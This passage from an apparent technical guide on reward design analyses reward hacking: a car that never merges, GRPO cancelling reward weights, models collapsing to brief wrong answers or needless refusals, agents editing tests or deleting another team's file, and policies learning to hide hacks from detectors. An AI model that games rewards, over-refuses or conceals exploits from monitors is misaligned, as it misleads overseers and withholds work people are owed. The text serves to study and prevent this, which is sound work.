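The clearest exploit came from rewarding the average speed of all cars where a ramp joins a motorway. Policies with small networks merged their car into the traffic, but policies with larger networks stopped it on the ramp so that the motorway traffic never had to slow down. Suppose ten cars are on the motorway and one is on the ramp. If merging slows all eleven to 25 metres per second, that is the average speed. If the car on the ramp stops and the others continue at 30, the average is 27.3, so the policy gets a higher reward even though its car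 never merges.

In the pandemic case, the reward omitted political cost, so restrictions that people would bitterly resent scored no worse than popular ones. *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), had already analysed such omissions mathematically. As Skalse and colleagues summarise the result, optimising a reward that covers only some of the relevant features can push the true reward arbitrarily low. The result assumes that each further gain in a feature is worth less than the last and takes more from the others. Under those conditions, the policy keeps sacrificing the omitted features for ever smaller gains in the rewarded ones.

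Only one of the four misweightings lowered the true reward, compared with three of the four ontological faults and the single scope fault. Waymo's test of collision weights is loosely consistent with this, since even large changes to the weight barely affected the collision score. With so few cases, this is only weak evidence that designers should check what they measure before adjusting the weights. A misweighted term can also have so little weight that it is effectively omitted, like collision damage in the original CARLA reward.

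Pan and colleagues varied the policy's capability by changing the size of its network, how long it trained, how finely it could control its actions, and how accurately it could observe its surroundings. More capable policies often earned more of the written reward and less of the true one. In the four cases with sudden shifts, the policy started behaving in a qualitatively different way once its capability passed some threshold. For example, the car stopped merging.

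Dharna and colleagues' collection supports the finding that reward hacking is widespread. They include cases involving foundation models, which learn from internet-scale data, and argue that these models' abilities can make the problem worse. But they chose cases for their surprising behaviour, so the collection can't show how often hacking occurs or whether it grows with capability. Skalse and colleagues' theorem implies that all nine faulty rewards could have been hackable in principle, including the four that did no harm, so a good result in one experiment doesn't show that a reward is safe.

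### Whether more optimisation always makes things worse

More capable policies don't always do worse on the true reward. In Pan and colleagues' Riverraid experiments, they did better despite both faults. The usual danger is that more optimisation helps at first and then does harm.

A simplified version of the corridor shows why. Suppose that at a speed of v metres per second, the robot covers 10v metres in a given period and makes v² close passes. The true objective gives 1 point per metre and deducts 5 per close pass. The table compares it with two written rewards, which deduct 4 and 2 points per close pass.

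| Speed (m/s) | True objective | Written reward, deducting 4 | Written reward, deducting 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.75 | 4.00 | 4.50 |
| 1.0 | **5.00** | 6.00 | 8.00 |
| 1.25 | 4.69 | **6.25** | 9.38 |
| 2.5 | −6.25 | 0.00 | **12.50** |

The best value in each column is in bold. If the cloned policy drives at 0.5 metres per second, training on either written reward improves the true objective at first. With a deduction of 4, the fully trained policy goes a little too fast but still does better than the cloned one. With a deduction of 2, it ends up doing far worse than the cloned one, and the designers would have done better to stop training when it reached 1 metre per second. In both cases, the gap between the written and true scores grows with speed even while the true score is improving, so a widening gap alone isn't a reason to stop.

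In this example, the true score changes smoothly, and designers who measured it regularly would see it level off before it fell. Sudden changes are harder to catch. Skalse and colleagues mention a simulated running robot, Half-Cheetah, that discovered a kind of cartwheel and ran so much better than before that it broke the simulator. A policy can just as suddenly find an exploit that earlier checkpoints never tried. A short run with a small network can therefore reveal some flaws in a reward but can't rule out others. The designers need to repeat the staged door encounters with the final network after the full length of training, and whenever they give the robot better sensors or finer control.

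## When an easy reward term drives out a hard one

The reward for a language model often adds a term that is hard to earn, such as one for a correct answer, to one that almost any model can earn by changing its style. The easy term may reward a short answer, a required format or a refusal. Designers usually give the hard term a larger weight and expect the model to prioritize it. But with GRPO, the relative of PPO that many language-model projects now use, simple arithmetic can prevent the model from doing so.

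### How GRPO can erase a weight

DeepSeek introduced GRPO in 2024 for mathematical reasoning. It keeps PPO's clipped objective but has no critic. Instead, the model writes a group of n answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the average reward in the group and s is the standard deviation. Dividing by s puts the advantages from every prompt on a similar scale, but it also cancels any factor that all the rewards in a group share.

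Suppose the reward is 0.9 for a correct answer plus 0.1 for a brief one. On a hard question, the model writes eight answers. None is correct, and one is brief. The average reward is 0.0125 and the standard deviation is 0.033, so the brief answer's advantage is (0.1 − 0.0125)/0.033, or about 2.65. If brevity had a weight of 0.9, the average and the standard deviation would both be nine times as large, and the advantage would still be 2.65. (Some software uses the sample standard deviation, which gives 2.47, again for any weight.)

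The weights matter only when at least one answer in the group is correct:

| Group of eight answers | Weights | Correct answer | Brief, wrong answer | Long, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One brief, none correct | 0.9 and 0.1 | – | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| One brief, one correct | 0.9 and 0.1 | 2.63 | −0.08 | −0.42 |
| One brief, one correct | Equal | 1.73 | 1.73 | −0.58 |

A small weight on brevity therefore protects correctness on questions the model sometimes gets right, but not on those it always gets wrong. If each answer has a 5% chance of being correct, 66% of groups contain no correct answer. Because the same network answers every prompt, a habit of brief guessing learned on hard questions can also spread to questions the model could have solved.

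The Dr. GRPO variant does not divide by s, the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The weight therefore still affects the advantage: the only brief answer gets an advantage of 0.09 when the weight is 0.1 and 0.79 when it is 0.9.

### Terms with different spreads, and totals that look alike

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) showed another problem with the division in *MO-GRPO*: the reward terms with the largest variance dominate GRPO's advantages. When the terms are uncorrelated and the group is large, a term's correlation with the advantage is the term's standard deviation divided by the total reward's. If two terms have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, so the first has little effect on training.

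In one experiment, researchers trained models to translate English into Japanese, with one reward term for accuracy and another for how easy the Japanese was to read. The readability scores varied more. A Llama model trained with GRPO learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped using Japanese characters altogether. One of its outputs was a simple English sentence, which scored 0.99 for readability.

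The fix, MO-GRPO, computes a separate normalised advantage for each reward term and adds the results. When Llama was trained with GRPO, a language-model judge preferred its translations to those of the untrained model 35.6% of the time. With MO-GRPO, the figure was 68.8%. With two other models, GRPO beat the untrained model, but by less than MO-GRPO did.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) found in the NVIDIA paper *GDPO* that GRPO can also give the same advantages to different results. With two answers and two terms worth 1 point each, total scores of 0 and 1 give advantages of −0.71 and 0.71, and so do scores of 0 and 2, even though the second answer did twice as well. GDPO also normalises each term within the group, then applies the weights, adds the terms and rescales the sums over the whole batch. In this example, earning both points now gives 1.41 before the final rescaling.

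MO-GRPO normalises each reward term, which cancels any weight the designer applied to it beforehand. GDPO applies the weights after normalising, so a lone brief answer gets a ninth as much advantage when brevity has a weight of 0.1 as when it has a weight of 0.9.

In Liu and colleagues' tests on calling software tools, a small model averaged 32.8% accuracy with GDPO, compared with 30.2% with GRPO, and the share of correctly formatted answers rose from 76.3% to 80.7%. The simple remedy of leaving out the division by s, as Dr. GRPO does, produced no correctly formatted answers.

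GDPO's better normalisation didn't stop the easy term from dominating early in training. Liu and colleagues rewarded a 1.5-billion-parameter model for correct mathematics and for answers under 4,000 tokens. With or without GDPO's normalisation, the model earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while correctness fell. Correctness recovered better afterwards with GDPO. With a larger model, cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often answers were too long, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect.

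Normalising each term separately can also amplify noise. He, Bi and colleagues (2026) point out in *SAW* that once a model has nearly mastered a term, the remaining differences between answers are mostly random, but GDPO scales them to the same size as real differences in other terms. SAW lowers a term's weight as its standard deviation shrinks relative to its average. The gains were small. For example, tool-calling accuracy rose from 33.8% to 34.0% for one model and from 35.6% to 36.6% for another.

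SAW's rule would be a poor choice for a safety term. If 99% of answers are safe, the safety reward's ratio of standard deviation to average is 0.10. For another reward, given half the time, the ratio is 1. SAW would therefore give safety about 9% of the total weight even though 1% of answers are still unsafe.

### A model of the hard and the easy term

In October 2026, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, asked when a sum of two reasonable terms will train a model to abandon the more important one. Their mathematical model has a primary term, such as correctness, and an auxiliary term, such as brevity. Each is either earned or not. For a given prompt, the policy chooses between three actions:

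- The *null* action earns neither term.
- The *easy* action always earns the auxiliary term, and also earns the primary term with probability η (eta). This is like writing a bare guess.
- The *hard* action earns both terms with probability η. Otherwise, it earns the primary term alone with probability ρ (rho), and nothing if it fails. This is like working through the problem.

η measures how compatible the two terms are, and ρ measures how often the hard approach succeeds. If each term is worth 1 point, the easy action's average reward exceeds the hard action's by (1 − η)(1 − ρ). With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, the easy action averages 1.10 and the hard one 1.01, because brevity succeeds every time and the hard approach solves the problem only nine times out of ten.

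Li and colleagues prove that GRPO will then make the easy action's probability approach 1, whatever policy it starts from. The theorem covers every *symmetric* rule (one that treats the two terms interchangeably) under which earning one term is better than earning none and earning both is no worse than earning one. It assumes that η and ρ are both below 1, and it describes GRPO's average update without clipping, the KL penalty or the randomness of finite samples.

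The proof compares the two actions using the same random draws. When the hard action earns both terms, so does the easy one. When the hard action earns only the primary term, the easy action earns only the auxiliary term, which is worth the same, and when the hard action fails, the easy action still earns the auxiliary term. The easy action therefore never earns less. An answer's advantage never falls when its own reward rises, so the easy action has the higher average advantage in every state of the policy.

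The easy action can take over even if it starts out less likely than the hard one. In one calculation, the policy began with a 45% chance of the hard action and a 5% chance of the easy one. The hard action's probability rose at first because it earned more reward than the null action, but after about 10,000 updates the easy action's probability had reached 99%. If the true objective puts 90% of its weight on the primary term, the hard action scores 0.83 and the easy one 0.19, so the policy's true score rises and then falls.

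The first theorem shows a problem with summing the rewards more than with GRPO. The easy action has the higher expected reward, so training with an exact policy gradient also leads to it. When designers add correctness and brevity with equal weights, they let being brief make up for being wrong.

GRPO matters when designers try to correct that rate. An exact policy gradient favors the hard action as long as the ratio of the auxiliary weight to the primary weight is below ρ. Li and colleagues calculated the limit on this ratio for GRPO with groups of eight and terms that never occur together. At ρ = 0.9, any auxiliary weight below the primary one was safe. At ρ = 0.5, the limit was 0.52 or 0.29, depending on the starting policy. At ρ = 0.2, even a ratio of 0.001 was too high, because most groups contained no primary success and dividing by s canceled the auxiliary weight. A training set with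 some very hard prompts may therefore have no safe weight.

### Brief, wrong answers

Li and colleagues then trained real language models on difficult mathematics problems. One auxiliary term rewarded answers under 200 tokens, a limit that correct answers can meet. The other, which represented a faulty grader, rewarded negative final answers, which are correct for only about 5% of the problems. The table shows *pass@4*, the share of new problems on which at least one of four attempts was correct, for two sizes of the Qwen3 model.

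| Training reward | Brevity, 1.7B | Brevity, 4B | Negative answer, 1.7B | Negative answer, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.481 | 0.634 | 0.481 | 0.634 |
| Equal weights | 0.138 | 0.220 | 0.026 | 0.041 |
| 0.9 correctness, 0.1 auxiliary | 0.202 | 0.213 | 0.040 | 0.616 |
| Equal weights, MO-GRPO | 0.151 | 0.217 | 0.033 | 0.021 |
| Auxiliary term only if correct | 0.453 | 0.581 | 0.494 | 0.632 |

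When correctness and brevity had equal weight in the reward, the average answer shrank to nine tokens. In one example, the smaller model was asked for the remainder when 46⁹²⁵ is divided by 21. After training on correctness alone, it worked through the problem in 205 tokens and got the right answer, 4. After training on the sum of the two rewards, it gave the wrong answer, 1, with no working. With the other auxiliary term in place of brevity, nearly every final answer was negative.

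Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 kept the 4B model's score near 0.63 on the negative-answer test but failed completely with the 1.7B model. With the brevity term, they failed at both sizes. Before training, the 4B model's pass@4 was 0.076, lower than the 1.7B model's 0.140, so a designer couldn't have predicted the difference on the negative-answer test from the initial success rate. On that test, every auxiliary weight from 0.1 to 0.5 eventually led to the same collapse in the 1.7B model, although smaller weights delayed it.

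(The untrained scores are a poor baseline, because the experiment cut answers off at 512 tokens and the untrained models averaged nearly 500. Much of the improvement from training may come simply from finishing in time.)

Several standard remedies failed too. A KL penalty with β = 0.01 didn't stop the collapse, while β = 1 prevented it but also prevented nearly all learning. Dr. GRPO collapsed with equal weights, as the theorem predicts. A Lagrangian method, a type of constrained training that a later section covers, also collapsed. Giving 1 point only to answers that were both correct and brief also produced nine-token guesses. That rule rewards a lucky guess but gives no credit for a long, correct solution.

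The effect also appeared in programming. When Li and colleagues rewarded programs for passing tests and for finishing within 3 milliseconds, a limit no correct program could meet, the 4B model's pass@4 fell from 0.593 to 0.108. The smaller model's fell to zero, and it wrote programs that printed a constant without reading their input. A 30B model trained with the negative-answer term matched the correctness-only model for most of its training, but then its accuracy collapsed from about 0.7 to 0.04.

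### Crediting the easy term only after the hard one

The last row of the table shows Li and colleagues' own method, *Trust-Anchored Gating* (TAG). For a correctness term C and a brevity term B, each 0 or 1, the reward is

$$r = C \cdot \frac{1 + \lambda B}{1 + \lambda}$$

With λ = 1, a correct and brief answer earns 1, a correct long answer earns 0.5, and any wrong answer earns 0. In a group with no correct answers, every reward is zero, so a brief answer gets no advantage. A second theorem shows that with this reward, GRPO in the two-term model approaches the hard action from any starting policy, provided the hard action sometimes succeeds and λ is positive.

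On the 4B model, TAG brought pass@4 back up from 0.220 to 0.581, with answers 44% shorter than the correctness-only model's. The shorter answers account for the remaining gap to that model's 0.634. Changing λ from 0.25 to 4 made little difference to the smaller model's accuracy.

Liu and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in January 2026. Before GDPO training, their 7-billion-parameter model scored 55.4% on the AIME mathematics competition, and 86% of its answers were over the length limit. GDPO with an ordinary length reward cut overlong answers to 0.2% but reduced accuracy to 53.1%. When they gave the length reward only to correct answers, accuracy rose to 57.7%, with 12.3% of answers over the limit. This also made the effect of changing the length reward's weight more predictable.

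Gating doesn't remove the need to check exchange rates. Suppose a bare guess on yes-or-no questions is right half the time, while a long solution is right 90% of the time. With λ = 1, the guess earns 0.5 on average and the solution earns 0.45, so the gated reward still favours guessing. With λ = 0.25, a correct long answer earns 0.8, so the solution averages 0.72 and the reward favours it over the guess, which still averages 0.5. The second theorem excludes this example by assuming that the hard action produces a correct, brief answer as often as the easy one does.

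Gating also makes the terms rise and fall together, which complicates any later adjustment. Olaleye, Meribe and Adepoju (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, tried to remove this correlation before adding the terms. Their correction gives the lighter of two terms a negative weight if the correlation is high enough (above 0.55 for weights of 1 and 0.3). In a mathematics experiment with two almost identical terms, the model therefore learned to avoid the required format, and its format score fell from 0.67 to 0.13. On tool calling with three terms, the method raised the training reward by 3.8% but did not improve accuracy on new tasks.

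TAG also requires one term to be chosen as primary. Li and colleagues automate this choice by training briefly on each term alone and selecting the one that moves the policy least from its starting point, measured by KL divergence per token. They reason that an exploit usually requires behaviour the original model almost never shows. This method selected correctness in every experiment, but they warn that a small change doesn't guarantee that a term matches the true objective. For example, a model that already refuses many requests might need to change very little to refuse all of them.

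The auxiliary terms in these experiments were artificial, and each experiment had one obvious primary goal. The theorems cover rewards with two all-or-nothing terms, while many real rewards give partial credit. Li and colleagues leave open how to handle several primary goals, and safety training usually has at least two.

### Safety terms that a refusal can satisfy

For a safety reward, the easy behaviour is often refusal. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, studied this in July 2026 with models that answer questions about images. They first fine-tuned each model on demonstrations, then used GRPO with one of three hand-weighted rewards. The main part of the simplest reward depended only on how risky the request was and whether the answer contained a phrase such as "I cannot":

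| Request | Refuse | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | +3 | −3 |
| Harmless | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Ambiguous | +2 | +0.5 |

Refusing a risky request scored 6 points more than answering it, while answering a harmless one scored only 3 points more than refusing. A model that couldn't tell the two apart therefore scored higher on average by refusing whenever more than a third of requests were risky. In the basic training set, 36% were risky, so refusing everything averaged +0.12 points and answering everything averaged −0.12. The reward also gave full credit for any answer to a harmless question, right or wrong. Yao and colleagues chose these weights to encourage over-refusal, so the results show what such a reward can do but don't indicate how often designers write one.

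A much larger model judged the results and classed 42.6% of the 2-billion-parameter model's answers as reward hacking, mainly needless refusals and generic replies. The rate fell to 18.3% for a 32-billion-parameter model, but 54.9% of that model's answers were still worse than before reinforcement learning. Adding ambiguous requests to training and testing made the problem worse and raised the smallest model's hacking rate to 48.1%.

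The second reward added points for sharing words with a reference answer and replaced the 2-point bonus for refusing ambiguous requests with a small penalty. Hacking fell to 25.5% for the smallest model and 11.9% for the largest. Both changes were made at once, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

The third reward was meant to make the models use the image. It added points for mentioning objects from a prepared list of what the image contained, and deducted points for words that appeared in neither the list nor the reference answer. The hacking rate had been falling, but with this reward it rose by 2 to 3 percentage points at every model size. A model can name a knife in the picture without using it to answer the question, and Yao and colleagues describe some models as inventing visual evidence. With only 320 test questions, each increase could be due to chance, though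 the rate rose at all four model sizes. When they used a large model to check the evidence on questions about charts, hacking fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. They conclude that the quality of the check matters more than the amount of visual information in the reward. But the task changed along with the checker, so this comparison is only suggestive.

A separate stress test gave 5 points for one exact refusal sentence and usually deducted 1 for a normal answer. Models converged on that sentence regardless of the question. GRPO's hacking rate was 48% to 53%, compared with 67% to 68% for another algorithm, RLOO. GRPO's division by the standard deviation seems to have helped by shrinking the exceptionally large reward.

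An agent can also satisfy an easy safety term by doing nothing. In *CorrGRPO*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) trained software agents to complete a user's task while ignoring malicious instructions hidden in the data they read. The agent got 1 point for completing the task and 1 point if the attack failed. An agent that never uses its tools can earn the second point every time. After GRPO training, one 7-billion-parameter agent did very well on tasks like those it had trained on, but on a separate benchmark, its success at ordinary tasks with no attack fell from 64.8% to 30.0%. Two other models showed no such fall, and Hu and colleagues don't establish the cause. With their alternative divisor, based on correlations between the terms, the agent's success fell only to 59.8%, but the reward still gave a point for doing nothing.

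### Fitting the weights to written rules

In 2024, OpenAI tried to balance refusal and helpfulness without guessing each weight. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues wrote safety rules as short true-or-false statements about an answer, such as that it apologises or that it judges the user. A language model estimated the probability that each statement was true. The total reward was a weighted sum of these probabilities plus the score from an ordinary reward model for helpfulness.

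The researchers then specified how answers should rank for each kind of request. For a clearly harmful request, a short, polite refusal ranked above a judgemental one, and both ranked above compliance. For a harmless request, a helpful answer ranked above any refusal. They fitted the weights to model-written examples by minimising the average of

$$\max\left(0,\ 1 + R_{\text{worse}} - R_{\text{better}}\right)$$

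where R is the total reward, including the helpfulness score. If the helpfulness model scores a dangerous answer 3 points above a refusal, the rule terms have to favour the refusal by at least 4 points for this loss to reach zero.

The method scored 97.1 on a measure that combines avoiding unsafe answers with avoiding needless refusals, compared with 91.7 for a baseline trained on human feedback. The fitting automates the earlier check of ranking runs by their return, and it calibrates the safety terms against the helpfulness score they have to outweigh. Like that check, though, it covers only the kinds of answer in its examples.

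### Choosing the primary goal

Li and colleagues' gate works because a wrong answer is useless however brief it is. Safety and helpfulness have no such fixed order of priority. If designers give safety credit only to helpful answers, refusing to explain how to make a weapon earns nothing, while a clear explanation earns partial credit. If they give helpfulness credit only to safe answers, refusing any harmless question still earns partial credit.

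The second order is much less dangerous, and a helpful answer to a plainly harmless question still scores higher than a refusal. A more precise solution is to make the primary goal depend on the request, as OpenAI's rankings did. The goal is then an appropriate refusal when the request is harmful and a useful answer when it is harmless. This moves the difficulty to classifying requests, especially borderline ones, where Yao and colleagues found the most hacking. Someone has to decide what counts as a good answer to those requests before setting weights to reward it.

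A safety-first gate also sets how much risk is acceptable on borderline requests. Suppose an unsafe answer earns 0, a refusal earns 0.99, and a safe, helpful answer earns 1. Answering then has a higher expected reward than refusing only if the answer is unsafe less than 1% of the time.

GRPO can undo that choice. Suppose attempts at a request are unsafe 5% of the time, so the model should refuse, and a group has four attempts and four refusals. In 81% of such groups, all four attempts are safe. The attempts get a reward of 1 and the refusals get 0.99, but subtracting the mean and dividing by the tiny standard deviation turns these into advantages of +1 and −1. When one attempt is unsafe, its advantage is −2.65, but the other three attempts get about +0.40 each and the refusals get +0.36. Averaged over these groups, attempting has a clearly positive advantage, so GRPO trains the model to attempt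 requests at five times the acceptable risk.

Without the division by s, the average advantage has the right sign, but the earlier experiments show that omitting it can cause other failures. Designers who keep the division should measure the rate of unsafe answers separately for each kind of request, because carefully chosen gate values don't guarantee the intended level of risk.

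## Detecting reward hacking during and after training

The total reward can't reveal reward hacking, so designers need other measurements. A basic monitoring routine has five parts:

1. Plot every reward term separately, as well as the total.
2. Track an outcome measure that never enters the reward, such as performance in staged encounters.
3. Record the KL divergence from the reference policy. It grows during healthy learning too, but a sharp rise shows which checkpoints to inspect.
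4. Watch the highest-reward episodes from every saved checkpoint, plus a random sample.
5. Train at least once for much longer than the tuning runs, because an exploit may appear late and, as in Pan and colleagues' experiments, suddenly.

### A log from the corridor

Suppose the delivery robot gets 1 point per metre and loses 0.01 per step, 0.1 for each step within half a metre of a person, and 190 for a collision. It passes three people on each trip. At every checkpoint, the designers stage encounters in which someone steps out of a doorway. The robot passes the test if it stops or stays at least half a metre away. In this invented log, the reward columns are averages per trip.

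| Updates | Progress | Time | Close passes | Collisions | Total | KL from cloned policy | Encounters passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.8 | −2.0 | −3.0 | −3.8 | 11.0 | 0 | 70% |
| 200 | 19.9 | −1.6 | −2.4 | −1.9 | 14.0 | 0.8 | 82% |
| 400 | 19.9 | −1.3 | −2.0 | −1.9 | 14.7 | 3.1 | 74% |
| 600 | 19.9 | −1.0 | −1.5 | −1.9 | 15.5 | 12.5 | 51% |

The total reward rises throughout. After update 200, however, the collision term stays at one crash in 100 trips, and the whole gain of 1.5 points comes from the time and close-pass terms. The best episodes show that the close-pass term improves because the robot has doubled its speed from 1 to 2 metres per second, not because it passes people more safely. The penalty is charged at each step, so passing someone twice as fast halves it. The extra speed causes no more collisions in the training simulator because people seldom step out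 of doorways there, whereas they always do in the staged encounters.

The designers would have seen nothing wrong if the tuning runs had stopped at 200 updates. The number of encounters tested at each checkpoint also matters. With 200 encounters, the fall from 82% to 74% could just about be chance, but the fall to 51% could not. The ranking in Verma's 36-sample evaluation changed when he expanded it to 500 samples.

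Reward and accuracy can diverge for a long time during training. In one of Verma's runs, the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. In such cases, he first checks the reward components separately and audits the model's behaviour. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) explains why an audit is necessary. If the program that scores answers accepts some wrong ones, you can't tell them from the right ones by their scores, so you need information from outside the reward.

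The outcome measure can also become less reliable if designers keep using the same staged encounters to choose checkpoints, because they are selecting for performance in those particular encounters. They should keep a second set of encounters for the final decision.

### The paired test

Watching an episode can show that a policy behaves badly, but not whether the reward encourages it. To test this, designers can take a suspect episode, change the bad behaviour and as little else as possible, and score both versions with the same reward. If the edited version scores lower, the reward encourages the bad behaviour.

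For the robot, they could take one fast pass and slow it from 2 metres per second to 1 over the metre nearest the person:

| Version | Steps near the person | Time | Close pass | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2 m/s | 5 | −0.05 | −0.50 | −0.55 |
| Edited, 1 m/s | 10 | −0.10 | −1.00 | −1.10 |

Driving considerately lowers the score by 0.55 points, and 0.50 of that comes from the close-pass penalty, which was supposed to encourage considerate driving. Halving the time penalty would therefore barely help. If the close-pass penalty were multiplied by the square of the speed, the fast pass would lose 2 points and the slow one 1, and the edited version would score 0.95 higher than the original.

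Editing a log by hand can produce a run that the robot couldn't have driven. It is safer to restart the simulator from the same state, with the same people following the same paths, and change only the robot's speed. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) similarly pairs an original stretch of behaviour with an alternative that starts in the same state. The paper compares average rewards, but totals are better here because the penalties average 0.11 per step in both versions.

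It is hard to change only one attribute of a text at a time. *RATE* (2024) uses a language model to rewrite answers, for example to make the sentiment negative and leave everything else alone. But the rewriting may also tidy the grammar or change the length, and the reward may respond to those changes instead. The method therefore rewrites the answer a second time to restore the original sentiment. If the score doesn't return to its starting value, the rewriting itself has affected the reward, and the second rewrite can be used to correct for this.

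OpenAI used matched outputs instead of edited ones to trace a harmless but persistent habit. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models had begun to fill their metaphors with goblins and gremlins, and that no failing evaluation or jump in a training metric revealed the cause. Investigators compared answers to the same task with and without the creatures. A reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality favoured the answers with creatures in 76.2% of the datasets they audited. Matched answers can differ in other ways, so they give weaker evidence than a clean edit would, but they are easy to collect from existing training logs.

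The goblins also show how a paired test can mislead. The reward applied only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality, yet the habit grew by nearly the same proportion without that prompt. A paired test on ordinary answers could have found no reward for goblins. If the edited version scores higher, the behaviour may have spread from another situation, or the policy may have copied it from the demonstrations. The designers should repeat the test in several situations before they rule out the reward as the cause.

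Score differences can also help predict which habits will grow. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a calculation for GRPO in which a behaviour's log-odds rise if it earns more reward than the alternatives in the same group, and fall if it earns less. Beam's developers combined this reward advantage with how common each behaviour was after supervised fine-tuning, and used the resulting predictions to design filters and reward changes against habits such as unnecessary formatting. For the robot, a few hundred paired tests on the cloned policy's runs could give a similar early warning, but only about behaviour that someone thought to test.

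### How well automatic detectors work

Nobody can watch every episode, so researchers have built programs to find suspicious ones. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) tested six detectors together on games, simulated robots and navigation tasks. The detectors looked for signs such as the written reward drifting away from the true objective, or unusual sequences of actions. Three experts labelled 2,156 episodes and judged that 21.3% contained hacking. The detectors found 81.7% of those, and 78.4% of their alarms were correct.

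These rates imply that the detectors wrongly flagged about 6% of the clean episodes. That is tolerable when a fifth of episodes are hacked, but if only 1% were, 10,000 episodes would produce about 82 correct alarms and 600 false ones. With a stricter threshold, roughly 85–90% of alarms were correct, but the detectors found only 65–70% of the hacks. The method also needs a measurable true objective, which designers often lack. Akter (2026) reports similar figures for language models in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*. On 1,200 cases labelled by people, 74.2% of alarms were correct and the method found 78.6% of the hacks.

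Language models can act as judges of reward hacking. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents 154 hard programming problems in a folder where they could read and edit the tests, then compared seven judges with human review on 308 submissions. On clearly specified problems, two of the judges made no errors, and GPT-5 made one false alarm and missed no hacks. On nine problems whose tests rejected valid answers, every judge made at least three errors, although people could reasonably disagree about many of those cases. The sample contained only 12 hacks, and people reviewed mainly the submissions that some automatic check had flagged, so the judges may have missed others.

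Gabor and colleagues also hid some tests from the agents, which is the programming equivalent of staged encounters. In three cases Claude Code wrote a rule of thumb that passed every visible and hidden test without solving the general problem, because the hidden tests had the same gaps as the visible ones. Staged door encounters would have this weakness too if people always stepped out at the same pace.

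Finding when reward hacking began is harder than noticing it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested whether detectors could locate the start of hacking in six training runs. General-purpose coding agents often recognised the hacking but placed its start too early, because of superficial cues, or too late, when the shortcut was already dominant. Designers need to know the start so they can find a checkpoint from before the exploit, and they should therefore save samples throughout training.

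Some developers now audit complete runs, including every intermediate action. *Occamy-1.0* (2026) describes how the developers of an office-work agent looked for signs such as unusually high reward for little work. They confirmed four hacks in 4,352 runs, all from the same task, which suggests that fixing that task may be more useful than adding a general penalty. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) checks its automatic monitor against cheating that people found by hand, and treats the measured rates of cheating as lower bounds because the monitor can miss cases.

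### Why training against a detector can teach concealment

If the policy loses points whenever a detector finds a hack, the detector becomes another reward term, and the policy can exploit the detector's mistakes.

Suppose a ceiling camera detects dangerous passes, except those behind a pillar. At first, 8% of trips include a dangerous pass in view and 2% include one behind the pillar. A large penalty makes the visible passes less likely, but the hidden ones still save time and incur no penalty, so PPO keeps reinforcing them. After enough training, the rates could be 0% and 10%. The camera would then detect no dangerous passes, although the robot would be just as dangerous as before. This can happen without the policy intending to deceive anyone.

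*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports that penalising detectable hacks led language models to a high rate of undetectable ones. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a small language model on tasks with loopholes and penalised the hacks that a detector found. In their main coding task, most runs still ended in hacking. A detector's accuracy before training poorly predicted its accuracy during training. Simulated detectors that made random errors worked better than real ones of similar accuracy, because random errors give the policy no pattern to exploit.

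Keeping a second detector out of the reward does not fully protect its accuracy. Wong and colleagues found that judges the model had never trained against also lost accuracy, probably because the judges shared weaknesses. *Held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained* reports preliminary experiments in which training against a language-model judge sometimes weakened a separate detector that read the model's internal activity.

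A low detector score is weak evidence of good behaviour once the detector has influenced training. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) found the same low score in runs with little hacking and in runs with almost entirely hacking, which differed only in their random seed. This makes it harder to interpret results like those in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), where confirmed hacks received zero reward and the confirmed-hack rate stayed below 2% throughout training. The low rate may well reflect a real success, particularly as the developers also closed loopholes in the tasks, but it excludes any hacks the check missed.

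Penalties can help. Wong and colleagues got much better results on two other tasks with changes such as stronger judges, more sensitive thresholds and easier training problems, but no method fully stopped hacking without some loss of performance. For the corridor, the simplest course is to use the camera's alarms to find and fix faults in the reward, without making the alarms part of the reward.

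### How often current agents cheat

The security company Gray Swan measures cheating in finished language-model agents. In December 2026, its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covered 20 models, with rates averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the highest rate was 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The tests count tampering with a scorer as cheating, but also crossing other boundaries. For example, one agent, asked to free up space in a shared file store, deleted a file that another team was still using. The figures don't show whether hand-weighted rewards caused the cheating, because the models also differ in their data, training methods and safeguards.

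### Accepting or rejecting a trained policy

Designers should set the limits before training, while they have no favourite checkpoint to defend. For the delivery robot, they might accept a policy only if it meets all of these conditions:

- **Crash rate:** the test shows with 95% confidence that the robot crashes less than once in 1,000 trips. A single crash during the test raises the number of trips needed from about 3,000 to about 4,750.
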